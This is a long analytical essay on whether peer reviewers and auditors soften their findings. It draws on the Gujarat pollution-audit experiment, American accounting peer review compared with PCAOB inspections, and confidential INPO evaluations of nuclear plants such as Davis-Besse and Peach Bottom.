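Industry reviewers also deliver their criticism in person, which journal referees usually avoid. *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007) tested the effect of expecting to do this on business students who played supervisors. Each student rated a fictitious subordinate who had done a clerical task either moderately badly or very well. The researchers told some students that they would have to give the subordinate feedback. Some also saw a self-rating supposedly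 written by the subordinate. Both the expected conversation and the self-rating made students more lenient towards poor work, and students who had both gave the highest ratings.

The subordinate did not exist and could do nothing to the student, so retaliation cannot explain the leniency. Expecting an awkward conversation seems to have been enough to cause it. The result for self-ratings also matters because nuclear plants are advised to assess themselves before a review. A reviewer who reads the plant's flattering account of its own maintenance before inspecting it may grade the maintenance more kindly. Extrapolating from undergraduates rating clerical work to plant reviews is a fairly big leap, but having reviewers write down their own grades before reading the plant's self-assessment would take little effort.

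Reviewers may also be franker when their findings will not be public. Holtz and Fradkin describe research on Upwork, a site for freelance workers, where public ratings rose steadily from 2005. By 2014, 80.7 percent of them were between 4.75 and 5 stars out of 5. Low ratings lose freelancers work, so clients felt bad about giving them, and the standard for a "bad" rating rose. Private feedback did not show this pattern. The research supports this idea, though it was not an experiment and Upwork's clients are not the freelancers' peers.

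### Auditors in Gujarat who no longer depended on the plant

In these experiments the person under review did not choose or pay the reviewer. The best evidence on reviewers who are chosen and paid by the people they review comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

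The scheme's rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the results were unreliable. Plants that reported a payment said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

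Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants that were eligible for the audit in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed scheme for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before. The reform had four parts:

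- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and typically about ten days later. Auditors knew that these "backchecks" could happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

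Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of the plants that were still under the old scheme. The auditors there did not know this might happen. The comparison is, in effect, a benchmark inspection of the auditors, and for particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys) it gave these results:

| Share of particulate readings | Auditors | Repeat measurements |
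|---|---|---|
| Old scheme: above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old scheme: just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed scheme: just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old scheme reported that most plants were slightly under the limit, where a reading was unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The reform cut such false reports by about 80 percent. It also reduced the average gap between auditors' reports and the colleges' measurements by nearly 70 percent, though some false reporting continued, as the last row of the table shows.

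Some audit firms worked under both schemes at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its audits were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit at plants under the reformed scheme. The same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them and who might check their work, so the reform did not simply attract more honest auditors.

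The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed scheme than at the others. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water had no further treatment, nearly seven times the legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

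The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punishes plants. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. It was therefore mainly the worst offenders that feared honest reports. The estimated average reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

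### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the reform's parts, because every plant in the reformed scheme got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected some parts to fail alone. Auditors who got a higher fee without any checks could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. With backchecks but no random assignment, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, since plants could still choose whom to hire.

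There is some evidence on the separate effects of two of the four parts, incentive pay and backchecks. When incentive pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the reformed scheme jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This suggests that paying for accuracy added to the effect of the other three parts, but the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have changed at the new year. The evidence for backchecks is weaker. Under the old scheme, audit firms that had recently had a client backchecked started to report more accurately, possibly because they realised that anyone could be checked next.

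There is no experimental evidence on the effect of random assignment alone. This is unfortunate because random assignment would be one of the easiest features for a peer review system to copy. Accounting, where some reviewers are chosen and others appointed, offers only a less controlled comparison.

### How far the results carry over

None of the people in these experiments were engineers reviewing a dangerous plant. The Gujarat auditors were contractors competing for fees, and their old scheme was closer to corruption than to collegiality. Many of them probably took no readings, so they had no findings to soften. Nuclear reviewers receive only their costs and do not need to please a plant to make a living, so they mostly lack the temptation that paying them from a central pool would remove.

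Random assignment should carry over better, since it prevents a host from picking a reviewer known to be gentle. It does less to prevent reciprocity when the pool is small. Suppose five organisations review one another, and a lottery picks each one's reviewer every round. An organisation that has just received a harsh report has a one in four chance of reviewing its critic in the next round. The chance that this happens at least once in three rounds is about 58 percent (1 − 0.75³). With a hundred organisations, it would be about 3 percent. Barring organisations from reviewing their own recent reviewers would help, but in a pool of five it would leave only three candidates, who probably all know each other.

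Repeat measurement worked in Gujarat because two people can put the same instrument in the same chimney. No instrument measures whether a plant's managers listen to bad news. Sending a second team to a nuclear plant would also be expensive and disruptive, and the two teams could honestly disagree. But some parts of a review resemble a pollution reading, such as checking whether a valve opens or whether staff have done a test they signed for. A second team could recheck a random sample of those at moderate cost. If the first reviewers knew this might happen, they would have more reason to look for problems and report them.

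Simultaneous disclosure is harder to apply to industry peer review. A guest and a host review the same stay within days, but two power stations may review each other years apart, and a plant cannot wait that long to learn that its cooling system is faulty. The separate rating in the eBay experiment is more practical. Each reviewer could send a private grade to the central body, which would show the host plant only an average over several reviewers. The plant would still get the detailed findings it needs for repairs, and no single engineer would have to defend the grade at the exit meeting.

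The small effects on Airbnb may not carry over to industry. Airbnb guests could usually avoid a host they had criticised, whereas an engineer may depend on the same few colleagues for an entire career, which should make engineers more cautious. But engineers may also feel more pressure to speak up, because keeping quiet about a reactor could put lives at risk in a way that keeping quiet about a dirty kitchen does not. These experiments cannot show which consideration is stronger, because none of them varied how much harm silence would do.

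## Accounting firms: peer opinions compared with later inspections

The best measurements of how lenient peer reviewers are come from American accounting. Reviewers gave each firm a graded opinion, which the profession published, so researchers can compare the grades of about a thousand firms. In 2004, inspectors from outside the peer system began to examine many of the same firms, and their reports serve as a benchmark that most industries lack.

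### How firms reviewed one another

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national body, started its peer review programme in 1977. Accounting scandals had led a congressional subcommittee to call for government inspection, which the profession wanted to avoid. Participation was voluntary at first. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016), a survey of 47 studies, reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, later threatened to launch its own inspections if reviews did not become compulsory. Even so, the AICPA's members rejected compulsory review once before accepting it in 1988.

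A firm that audited public companies had to have a peer review every three years. It could ask the AICPA to appoint a team, use an association of accounting firms, or choose another firm to do the review. More than 90 percent chose another firm. If firm A reviewed firm B, the AICPA did not allow B to review A. *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) found no breaches of this rule among 1,001 reviews. But the rule did not prevent longer loops, in which A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A. Each of the five largest firms had only four others to choose from if it wanted a reviewer of its own size.

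Reviewers interviewed staff and read the working papers from a sample of audits, to judge whether the firm had sound procedures and followed them. They did not redo the audits. At the end they gave the whole firm one of four grades:

| Opinion | What the reviewer had found |
|---|---|
| Clean | No significant weaknesses |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | Significant weaknesses: more than a remote possibility that the firm had broken auditing standards |
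| Modified | Serious weaknesses: evidence that the firm had broken them |
| Adverse | Very serious weaknesses |

In one adverse opinion, the reviewer judged five of the six audits examined to be substandard. The opinions did not name the companies whose audits were weak.

A five-member Public Oversight Board, funded by the accounting firms' dues, supervised the programme. In 2000 an expert panel recommended telling reviewers that their main client was this board, as the public's representative, and not the firm under review. The AICPA's peer review committee rejected the idea, according to the board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002).

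### Deloitte's review of Andersen

In 2001 Deloitte & Touche reviewed Arthur Andersen, whose clients included the energy company Enron. Less than a week before the review's closing meeting, Enron announced that it would correct its accounts for the previous four years. Deloitte extended the review to include a sample of audits from Andersen's Houston office, which ran the Enron audit and was not in the original selection. It also checked Andersen's guidance on the kinds of transactions Enron had misreported. It did not review the Enron audits themselves, because the profession's standards normally excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit.

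Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. A few weeks later, Andersen announced that Deloitte had reviewed 240 of Andersen's audits and found "reasonable assurance" that the firm's quality controls met professional standards. The Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review* reported that Andersen called this the most extensive peer review in its history. Deloitte had also reviewed Andersen in 1998 and reported no problems. Soon after the new review, Andersen admitted that it had shredded documents about Enron.

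The case badly damaged peer review's reputation, but it is weak evidence that Deloitte softened its findings, because Deloitte had never read the audits in question. The grade also applied to Andersen's procedures as a whole, and under the programme's rules it gave no assurance about any single audit. The Public Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours observing the review and agreed with the result. Perhaps Andersen's procedures were mostly sound and one team ignored them. Or perhaps the reviewers and their supervisors shared the same mistaken idea of what sound procedures look like. The supervisors had ties to the profession, since the board's chairman had been an Andersen partner in the 1970s.

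The rule on lawsuits is a simpler explanation for why the review missed Enron. Clients and investors sue over the audits that seem to have gone worst, so the rule kept even the strictest reviewer from seeing some of the audits most likely to have failed.

### The end of the peer system

The Public Oversight Board voted in January 2002 to disband. The SEC and the profession had been negotiating a new system without it, and the firms had shown that they could limit its work. In May 2000, the AICPA section that funded the board refused to pay for special reviews of whether the big firms were financially independent of the companies they audited. Four months earlier, the SEC had announced that an investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of those firms, had found more than 8,000 violations of the independence rules.

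In a parting paper that Hilary and Lennox quote, the board wrote that peer review had lost credibility because it was "perceived as being 'clubby' and not sufficiently rigorous". Harold Williams, a former SEC chairman, told the Senate that the process was "too incestuous". Both criticisms concern the system's reputation more than its accuracy. In its final annual report the same spring, the board still held that peer review was improving firms' quality controls and audits. The SEC, however, listed the board's own ineffectiveness among its concerns in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2002).

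Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB employs its own inspectors, assigns them to firms, and is funded by fees on public companies. Its inspectors therefore don't rely on the firms they inspect, much as auditors paid from the central pool in the Gujarat trial didn't rely on the plants. Full inspections began in 2004. Firms with at least 100 public clients are inspected every year, and smaller firms every three years. Peer review continues, but mainly for audits of private companies.

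### What the opinions contained

Hilary and Lennox gathered 1,001 peer opinions from 1997 to 2003, excluding Andersen's. Of these, 960 (95.9 percent) were unmodified, 34 (3.4 percent) were modified and 7 (0.7 percent) were adverse. These counts alone may not show how much reviewers criticised the firms.

Only 453 of the opinions were clean. The other 507 unmodified opinions each described at least one significant weakness, so about 55 percent of all firms received some published criticism. The reviewers reported 1,125 weaknesses, 63 percent of which concerned the firm's audit work rather than its paperwork or staffing policies. The reviewers were willing to write weaknesses down but seldom called them serious. They would produce this pattern if they preferred a mild finding to either silence or full candour, but also if they were honest and most firms had moderate faults.

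Every firm could reply to its review in a published letter. Hilary and Lennox read all the letters and found no firm that disagreed with its reviewer, which they took as a sign that the weaknesses were real. It may also mean that reviewers dropped whatever the firm disputed before publishing. In the first few years after the PCAOB took over, 86 firms publicly contested its inspectors' findings. Some of those objections may have been self-serving, but it would be odd if none of a thousand peer reviews had contained a criticism that the firm thought unfair.

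### Which reviewers were stricter

If all reviewers applied the same standard, the opinion should not depend on who did the review. Hilary and Lennox tested this with a statistical model that predicts how bad an opinion will be, allowing for the firm's size, whether it faced a lawsuit and whether it had any public clients. Three kinds of relationship made a difference.

Reviewers were harsher on firms they competed with, defined in the model as cases where both firms were national or their offices were close together. The effect was larger with a cut-off of 50 miles than with one of 150 miles, as expected if rivalry was the cause. Firms picked their own reviewers, so the comparison is not an experiment. But a firm with something to hide would probably avoid a local rival. Reviewers who were not competitors would then have seen worse firms and still given better grades, so the true difference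 would be larger than the measured one.

Teams that the AICPA appointed were also harsher than teams from associations of firms. This result is based on 14 AICPA reviews, which firms had volunteered for, so it deserves much less weight than the result for competitors, which is based on 880 reviews.

Firms that reviewed others received more favourable opinions themselves. About a fifth of firms did this work, and the gap between them and the rest was larger than the gap between competitors and non-competitors. This may be because good firms are more likely to win review work, and firms that do it learn what reviewers look for. Or reviewers may have gone easy on firms that might judge them or their friends a few years later, an indirect favour that the ban on reciprocal pairs would not have prevented. Hilary and Lennox do not settle which explanation is right. Knowing whether the firms that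 reviewed others also did unusually well in PCAOB inspections would help.

### Correct rankings and lenient grades

The opinions did influence business. In the following year, firms with clean opinions increased their client numbers by 3.5 percent on average. Firms with unmodified opinions that listed weaknesses lost 0.3 percent, and firms with modified or adverse opinions lost 6.8 percent. Hilary and Lennox checked whether clients were just leaving firms they already knew to be bad, but found no link between the opinions and client changes in the year before publication. Clients reacted only to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves, such as poor internal controls, and not to visible ones, such as missing notes in the accounts. Clients seem to have learned from the opinions and believed them.

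Hilary and Lennox also checked the opinions against SEC enforcement cases over misleading accounts. Firms with clean opinions were less likely to have audited the companies involved, and the likelihood rose with the number of weaknesses reported. The misstatements dated from before the reviews, so reviewers may have detected real faults in the firms' work. However, only 33 of the 1,001 firms had such a client, and the SEC may have used the peer opinions to decide whom to investigate.

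Even if the opinions ranked firms correctly, reviewers could have been too lenient with all of them. If three firms have 4, 8 and 12 serious weaknesses and their reviewers each report half, the published numbers are 2, 4 and 6. A company that wants the best auditor will still choose the first firm, and the worst firm will still lose clients. But a regulator that considers more than six weaknesses unacceptable would pass all three firms when it should have failed two. Hilary and Lennox's tests compare firms with one another, so they would give much the same results whether reviewers reported all the weaknesses or only half.

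Uneven leniency does more harm than uniform leniency, which readers who know about it can correct by doubling the numbers. If the third firm finds a friendly reviewer who reports only a quarter of its weaknesses, its published total is 3, and it ranks above the second firm. The results for competitors suggest that this happened to some extent, and Hilary and Lennox warn that clients may have mistaken a clean opinion from a distant, non-competing reviewer for proof of quality.

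### Peer opinions against PCAOB reports

Anantharaman (2012), in *Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation*, compared firms' peer opinions with their later PCAOB reports. The peer opinions tended to be more favourable than the PCAOB reports when firms had chosen their own reviewers, and when the chosen reviewers were likely to have connections with the firm through earlier relationships. This is close to what collegial capture would predict. It is also harder to explain by differences in firm quality than the more favourable grades for firms that reviewed others, because each firm's peer opinion is compared with a PCAOB report on the same firm.

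Two kinds of closeness had the opposite effect. Reviewers who knew the industries of a firm's clients were less likely to give such favourable opinions, and reviewers from the same area were likely to be more negative than the PCAOB was later. Industry knowledge therefore seems to have made reviewers stricter, whereas knowing the people made them kinder. If so, an industry could get candour without giving up expertise by using expert reviewers who have no history with the firm, provided the review pool is large enough to contain some.

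The result for local reviewers fits the earlier one for competitors, but the explanations differ. Hilary and Lennox saw nearby firms as rivals, while Anantharaman's further analysis suggests that nearby reviewers could find more because they knew more about the firm under review. The difference matters when designing a review system, because strictness that came from rivalry would vanish if the rivals merged or started to cooperate, while local knowledge would last.

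Firms also seem to have avoided strict reviewers. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) followed 907 firms through two consecutive peer reviews. Of the 26 firms that received a modified or adverse opinion, 18 (69 percent) had a different reviewer the next time, compared with 283 of the 881 firms (32 percent) that received an unmodified one. The first group is small, and some of its reviewers may have chosen to leave a troublesome firm. But a reviewer who noticed the pattern would have learned that they would usually lose the next review if they gave a bad opinion. The number of weaknesses listed made no significant difference to whether a firm switched. A reviewer who wanted to keep the work could therefore mention many faults as long as the overall opinion stayed unmodified, and the thousand opinions roughly fit this pattern.

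Researchers disagree on how much the peer opinions were worth. Lennox and Pittman found that PCAOB inspectors reported more weaknesses at firms with bad peer opinions. The PCAOB apparently used the opinions to decide which firms to inspect first. Among the firms it inspected in 2004 that had an earlier peer report, 12 percent had received a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 3 percent in 2005 and none in the next two years. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, however, finds no evidence that peer opinions distinguished good auditors from bad ones, although it finds that PCAOB reports did. It measures audit quality by four signs in the clients' accounts, such as whether a company later had to correct them.

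These results may be compatible. Peer reviewers gave so few bad grades that readers could use the opinions to identify a handful of very weak firms and still learn little about the other 96 percent. Löhlein concludes that peer reviews and inspections both tend to be associated with better audits, but that the research findings conflict too much to settle much else.

### What investors and clients lost

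The new system published less about each firm. By law, the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. It also gives the firm no overall grade. The public part of a report lists defects in the audits that inspectors sampled.

| | Peer review before 2004 | PCAOB inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewer | Usually the reviewed firm | The PCAOB |
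| Reviewers | Practising accountants | Full-time inspectors, mostly with years in practice |
| Overall grade | Published | None |
| Faults in quality controls | Published | Secret if fixed within a year |
| Faults in audits | Published if they recur across the firm | Serious ones published one by one |

Lennox and Pittman examined 545 PCAOB reports up to the end of 2007 and found no sign that clients used them. Among firms with several reported weaknesses, 34 percent had a net loss of clients over the next year and 32 percent had a net gain. Clients had reacted mainly to the overall grade and the faults in quality controls in peer opinions, both of which the PCAOB leaves out. Lennox and Pittman concluded that the public knew less about differences between audit firms than before. Firms with bad peer opinions were especially likely to drop out of peer review once PCAOB inspections began.

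Investors may still have benefited from PCAOB inspections. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) measured how strongly share prices moved when a company announced unexpected profits. A stronger reaction suggests that investors trust the figures more, and reactions became significantly stronger after inspections started. The PCAOB reached audit firms at different times, so the researchers could compare companies whose auditors it had already inspected with companies whose auditors it had not. This makes the study better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. Two of the three researchers had ties to the PCAOB, one as a research fellow and the other as an adviser.

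Peer opinions helped clients choose between firms, although many people distrusted the peer review system. PCAOB inspections seem to have raised trust in audited accounts without helping anyone choose. A stricter inspector that published its grades might have done both. Lennox and Pittman suggested that PCAOB reports also include an overall evaluation and the faults in firms' quality controls.

### How good a benchmark the PCAOB is

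PCAOB reports listed 1.34 weaknesses on average and peer reports 0.98, even though the PCAOB's count leaves out faults in quality controls. Lennox and Pittman warn against reading this gap as proof that PCAOB inspectors were tougher than peer reviewers. The PCAOB lists each serious defect in each audit it samples, while peer reviewers reported only problems that occurred throughout the firm's work. Sample sizes also vary. If a firm has one public client, PCAOB inspectors look at one audit, and they may find nothing wrong because they have seen so little.

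An inspection could also come years after the peer review, which would make Anantharaman's comparison less precise for all firms. But the delay would not easily explain why the gap depended on who had chosen the reviewer, unless audit quality also declined faster at the firms that chose friendly reviewers.

Early PCAOB inspectors had spent an average of 12 years in public practice, so they probably shared some of the profession's blind spots. Like peer reviewers, inspectors interview staff, read working papers and announce their visits, which lets a firm tidy up first. Critics have also worried that full-time inspectors would fall behind practising auditors in expertise. Anantharaman found that reviewers with industry knowledge gave stricter reviews, which lends that worry some support.

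PCAOB inspectors, whose reports serve as the benchmark, may also have become more lenient over time. Anantharaman found that firms inspected later tended to get reports more favourable than their peer opinions, though these firms also had more time to prepare.

That possibility looks more serious now. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, examined its latest results for the four largest firms. The 2023 inspections found that firms had lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 26 percent of the audits examined. The share fell to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. At Ernst & Young, it fell from 37 to 28 to 5 percent. Kramer estimates that the overall figure for 2025 would have been 14 to 17 percent if the recent trend had continued.

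The firms may have improved that much. But the SEC had meanwhile replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget. Firms see their draft reports and can contest findings in secret, first before the board and then before the SEC. The PCAOB's chairman and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work for Ernst & Young, and Kramer asks whether they recused themselves from any challenge by the firm. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article describes its suspicions as speculative, and there is no public evidence that anyone removed a finding. Outsiders cannot see the drafts, so they cannot tell whether a firm improved or its report was softened, which is the same problem they had with peer review.

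These changes do not undermine the academic comparisons above, which use much older PCAOB reports. They would matter to anyone who repeated the comparisons with recent data. They would also matter to those who want a similar body to oversee AI auditors, because an inspector can be independent of the firms it inspects and still depend on the officials who appoint its board and approve its budget.

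## American nuclear operators: what the confidential reviews said

American nuclear operators kept almost all of their peer reviews secret, arguing that people speak more freely in private, whereas the accounting profession published its reviewers' grades. INPO, the institute the operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident, evaluates each plant about once every two years. Some of its reports and letters have leaked or ended up in government files, so outsiders can check how blunt its reviewers were at a few plants and whether bluntness was enough to get problems fixed.

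### What pushes INPO's reviewers towards candour

James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that INPO had about 400 staff, including about 60 on loan from utilities. He said its teams also borrowed reviewers from other plants for single evaluations, and that more than 13,000 people had served in this way. Stoneturn Consultants reprint his testimony.

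A permanent evaluator, unlike a borrowed engineer, has no plant for the host to retaliate against, but still works for the industry. Members' dues supplied most of INPO's $99 million budget, and its board consisted of utility executives. The board rarely overruled the staff, according to Stoneturn Consultants' summary of Rees's book.

INPO did not grade plants at first. Ellis told the commission that some members failed to act on INPO's findings in its first five years, so a group of senior executives recommended tougher language and a numerical rating for each plant. In the 1980s the worst rating was a 5. A numerical rating is harder to misread than diplomatic prose, although a reviewer can still soften a report by giving a plant a better rating than it deserves.

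After each evaluation, INPO briefs the utility's chief executive in front of the managers responsible for the plant. Claims Journal reported in 2010 that chief executives had to attend the closed meeting where they discussed the ratings, and that the heads of weak plants had to answer to the others. Michael Morris, whose company owned dozens of power plants, told the magazine that he always knew what was going on at its two nuclear reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

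Bad ratings also cost money. The utilities' joint insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers only INPO members and uses the ratings to set premiums. Plants with high ratings can get a discount, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned* (2014), a study of the Fukushima accident's lessons for American plants.

These consequences give plants a reason to act on findings, but they do less to make reviewers candid and may lead managers to press harder for a good grade. Permanent employment and secrecy protect the reviewers.

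### Secrecy in exchange for candour

INPO used to send its evaluation reports to the whole industry but later restricted each report to the utility concerned. Ellis testified that this made discussions of problems more open. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because INPO also toughened its language and introduced grades after its early years. Comparing old and new reports might not separate the effect of secrecy from that of those reforms.

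INPO officials told the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that publishing the reviews would discourage openness and put utilities on the defensive. They thought a utility worried about its finances and reputation might settle for meeting legal requirements instead of aiming higher, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). INPO fought the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader in court for nine years over access to its documents and won in 1993, according to Stoneturn Consultants. Rees was able to study INPO's papers only because one of its members, the Tennessee Valley Authority, is a federal agency and had to release them.

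Secrecy also reduced what the public learned from the government. The NRC, the government's nuclear regulator, published about 90 notices a year on potential safety problems. GAO found about 12 cases over two years in which NRC staff dropped a notice because INPO had already warned the industry. One of the dropped notices was about incorrectly set relief valves at three plants. INPO had sent its warning only to the operators, not to the public. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

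NRC inspectors could read INPO's evaluations at the plants, and from August 1990 they had to. But they could not take the reports away or base regulatory action on them. If a report raised an urgent safety question, they could ask the utility what it was doing about it. NRC staff could not name a case in which inspectors had done so, and said that inspectors usually knew about the serious problems already. Inspectors could therefore read a blunt finding without any government action following from it.

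The owner of the Columbia Generating Station in Washington State made a poor INPO assessment public in 2010. The National Research Council suggested that other companies publish summaries, which would be a compromise between full secrecy and full publication. A company's summary of its own review could be softer than the original.

### The leaked reports of 1993

In December 1993 Public Citizen, a campaign group that Nader had founded, published a comparison of 56 confidential INPO documents with the NRC's public periodic assessments of the same plants. The group's Critical Mass Energy Project, which opposed nuclear power, had obtained the documents. It concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues in all eight areas that INPO covered, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*.

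The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reported that the NRC had noted fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO identified in 1992 and 1993. INPO cited 35 problems with operator training and qualification, and the NRC addressed 13. INPO's reviewers also described rusted components and unrealistic emergency exercises.

INPO's reviewers wrote down many weaknesses that did not appear in the government's assessments. Public Citizen used this to accuse the NRC of abandoning tough regulation, but it is also evidence against a simple version of collegial capture, in which colleagues refuse to put criticism in writing.

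In a January letter to a senator, the NRC (1994) objected that the two kinds of document were not comparable. It said that an INPO report lists the detailed findings of one intensive visit of about two weeks, while the NRC's assessment summarises 12 to 24 months of inspections and other regulatory work and mentions individual findings only as examples. INPO also pursues standards of excellence that go beyond the law. A count of findings would therefore favour INPO even if both organisations had seen the same things and taken them equally seriously. On the point about excellence, Public Citizen replied that many of INPO's findings did concern safety, since badly trained operators might mishandle an emergency.

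In April the NRC (1994) published a detailed check of one plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio. INPO's January 1993 evaluation of the plant had five findings. Public Citizen classed three of them as missing from the NRC's assessment and two as contradicted by it.

| INPO's finding at Davis-Besse | Public Citizen's verdict on the NRC's assessment | What the NRC's own check found |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teamwork in simulated emergencies | Missing | Similar problems in its inspection reports |
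| Late or missing reports of equipment failures to INPO's database | Missing | Not covered, and not an NRC requirement |
| Unreliable checks on radiation badges | Missing | Not covered, but of minor significance |
| Radiation technicians unaware of lessons from past accidents | Contradicted | Mixed performance, generally good |
| Poor testing of workers' radiation skills | Contradicted | Related problems, but training not identified as the cause |

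The first row supports the NRC, because Public Citizen had looked only at the summary assessment, not the inspection reports behind it. The last row supports Public Citizen's view that INPO noticed important problems. INPO's reviewers watched a trainee make mistakes, including searching a contaminated rubbish barrel after taking off the outer gloves, and still pass the practical test with 95 percent. The plant had recorded about 265 staff contaminations against a goal of 50 or fewer. The NRC's assessment did not discuss general employee training.

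The NRC was defending its own work, so its judgement that the missing findings were minor deserves some suspicion. It did admit that a supervisor who should have read the INPO report had not, and that it had found similar concerns at other sites.

None of the five findings appeared in INPO's executive summary, which listed only the plant's strengths. The NRC inferred, perhaps correctly, that INPO did not consider the findings very significant. Still, anyone who read only the summary would not have learned about the trainee or the rubbish barrel, so even a confidential report that described problems frankly could open with a flattering account of the plant.

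The comparison cannot show whether INPO was blunt enough, because nobody knows how many weaknesses the plants had. It would have been more useful to count how many of the NRC's findings INPO had missed. The Davis-Besse papers allow a small version of this count. The NRC blamed most of the plant's operating problems on failures to follow procedures, inattention to detail and misoperated equipment, and none of INPO's five findings was about these. However, some of the NRC's examples date from after INPO's visit.

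Public Citizen, an anti-nuclear group, would not explain how it got its sample of documents, and someone who wanted to embarrass the NRC might have leaked the harshest ones. It also decided which NRC statements matched INPO's. The Los Angeles Times could not confirm that the documents were genuine, but the NRC later agreed that Public Citizen had reported the Davis-Besse findings accurately, which removes most of the doubt about that plant's documents.

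NRC inspectors who had watched INPO at work a decade earlier thought well of it. Some had joined INPO's teams on early evaluations, and NRC staff told GAO that these evaluations were similar to the NRC's own special team inspections but more comprehensive. Their opinion is evidence in INPO's favour from outside the peer system. But it also led the NRC to cut its special team inspections, which could have shown whether INPO remained strict, from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year.

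### Peach Bottom: warnings before the 1987 shutdown

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down the two reactors it ran at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, explained that the NRC had learned that month that control room operators had slept on duty and at times left the control room area unattended.

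INPO had been criticising the plant for over two years. Its president, Zack Pate, described this history in a January 1988 letter to a committee of the company's board, attaching earlier letters and reviewers' field notes. The company's president forwarded the package to the NRC (Austin, 1988). Pate chose the documents after the shutdown and had an interest in showing that INPO had given warning. But most of them date from the time of the events, and a reply from the company's chief executive, Lee Everett, confirms that the criticism reached him.

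| Date | INPO's action |
|---|---|
| January 1985 | Tells the chief executive that managers are unwilling to enforce standards |
| January 1986 | Gives the plant the lowest grade, 5 |
| April 1986 | Finds similar problems on a follow-up visit |
| November 1986 | Raises the grade to 4 |
| March 1987 | None: the NRC orders the shutdown |
| August 1987 | Tells a committee of the board that headquarters has not fundamentally changed |
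| September 1987 | Evaluates the plant again and returns it to grade 5 |
| January 1988 | Asks the company to show its criticisms to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC |

INPO's reviewers saw sloppy and unprofessional behaviour but did not see the operators sleeping. In December 1985 they recorded that operators read unauthorised material and that some handed over their shift in the locker room, which supervisors knew about. In April 1986 they watched a technical adviser kick an operator behind the knee while the operator was at the controls of a running reactor, and the supervisor who saw it did nothing.

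Six General Electric engineers revealed the sleeping. Philadelphia Electric had hired them in late 1986 to work alongside the operators on every shift. They first told the company's managers, without success, and then told the NRC. The company's own investigation later collected allegations against essentially all the control room operators. One witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

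An operator can easily stay awake on shift during a two-week INPO visit, but the engineers were there night after night. Some of the sleeping may also have started after October 1986, when INPO did its last evaluation before the shutdown. A shared blind spot probably doesn't explain why INPO missed the sleeping, since its reviewers readily recognised bad conduct when they saw it.

Pate was very direct in private. A letter to Everett in January 1986 described standards at the station as "unacceptably low". INPO's package of observations listed over 431 deficiencies. INPO had put only three of the 44 other plants it had evaluated in the past year in the lowest category. Pate later told the board committee that the operators' behaviour was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

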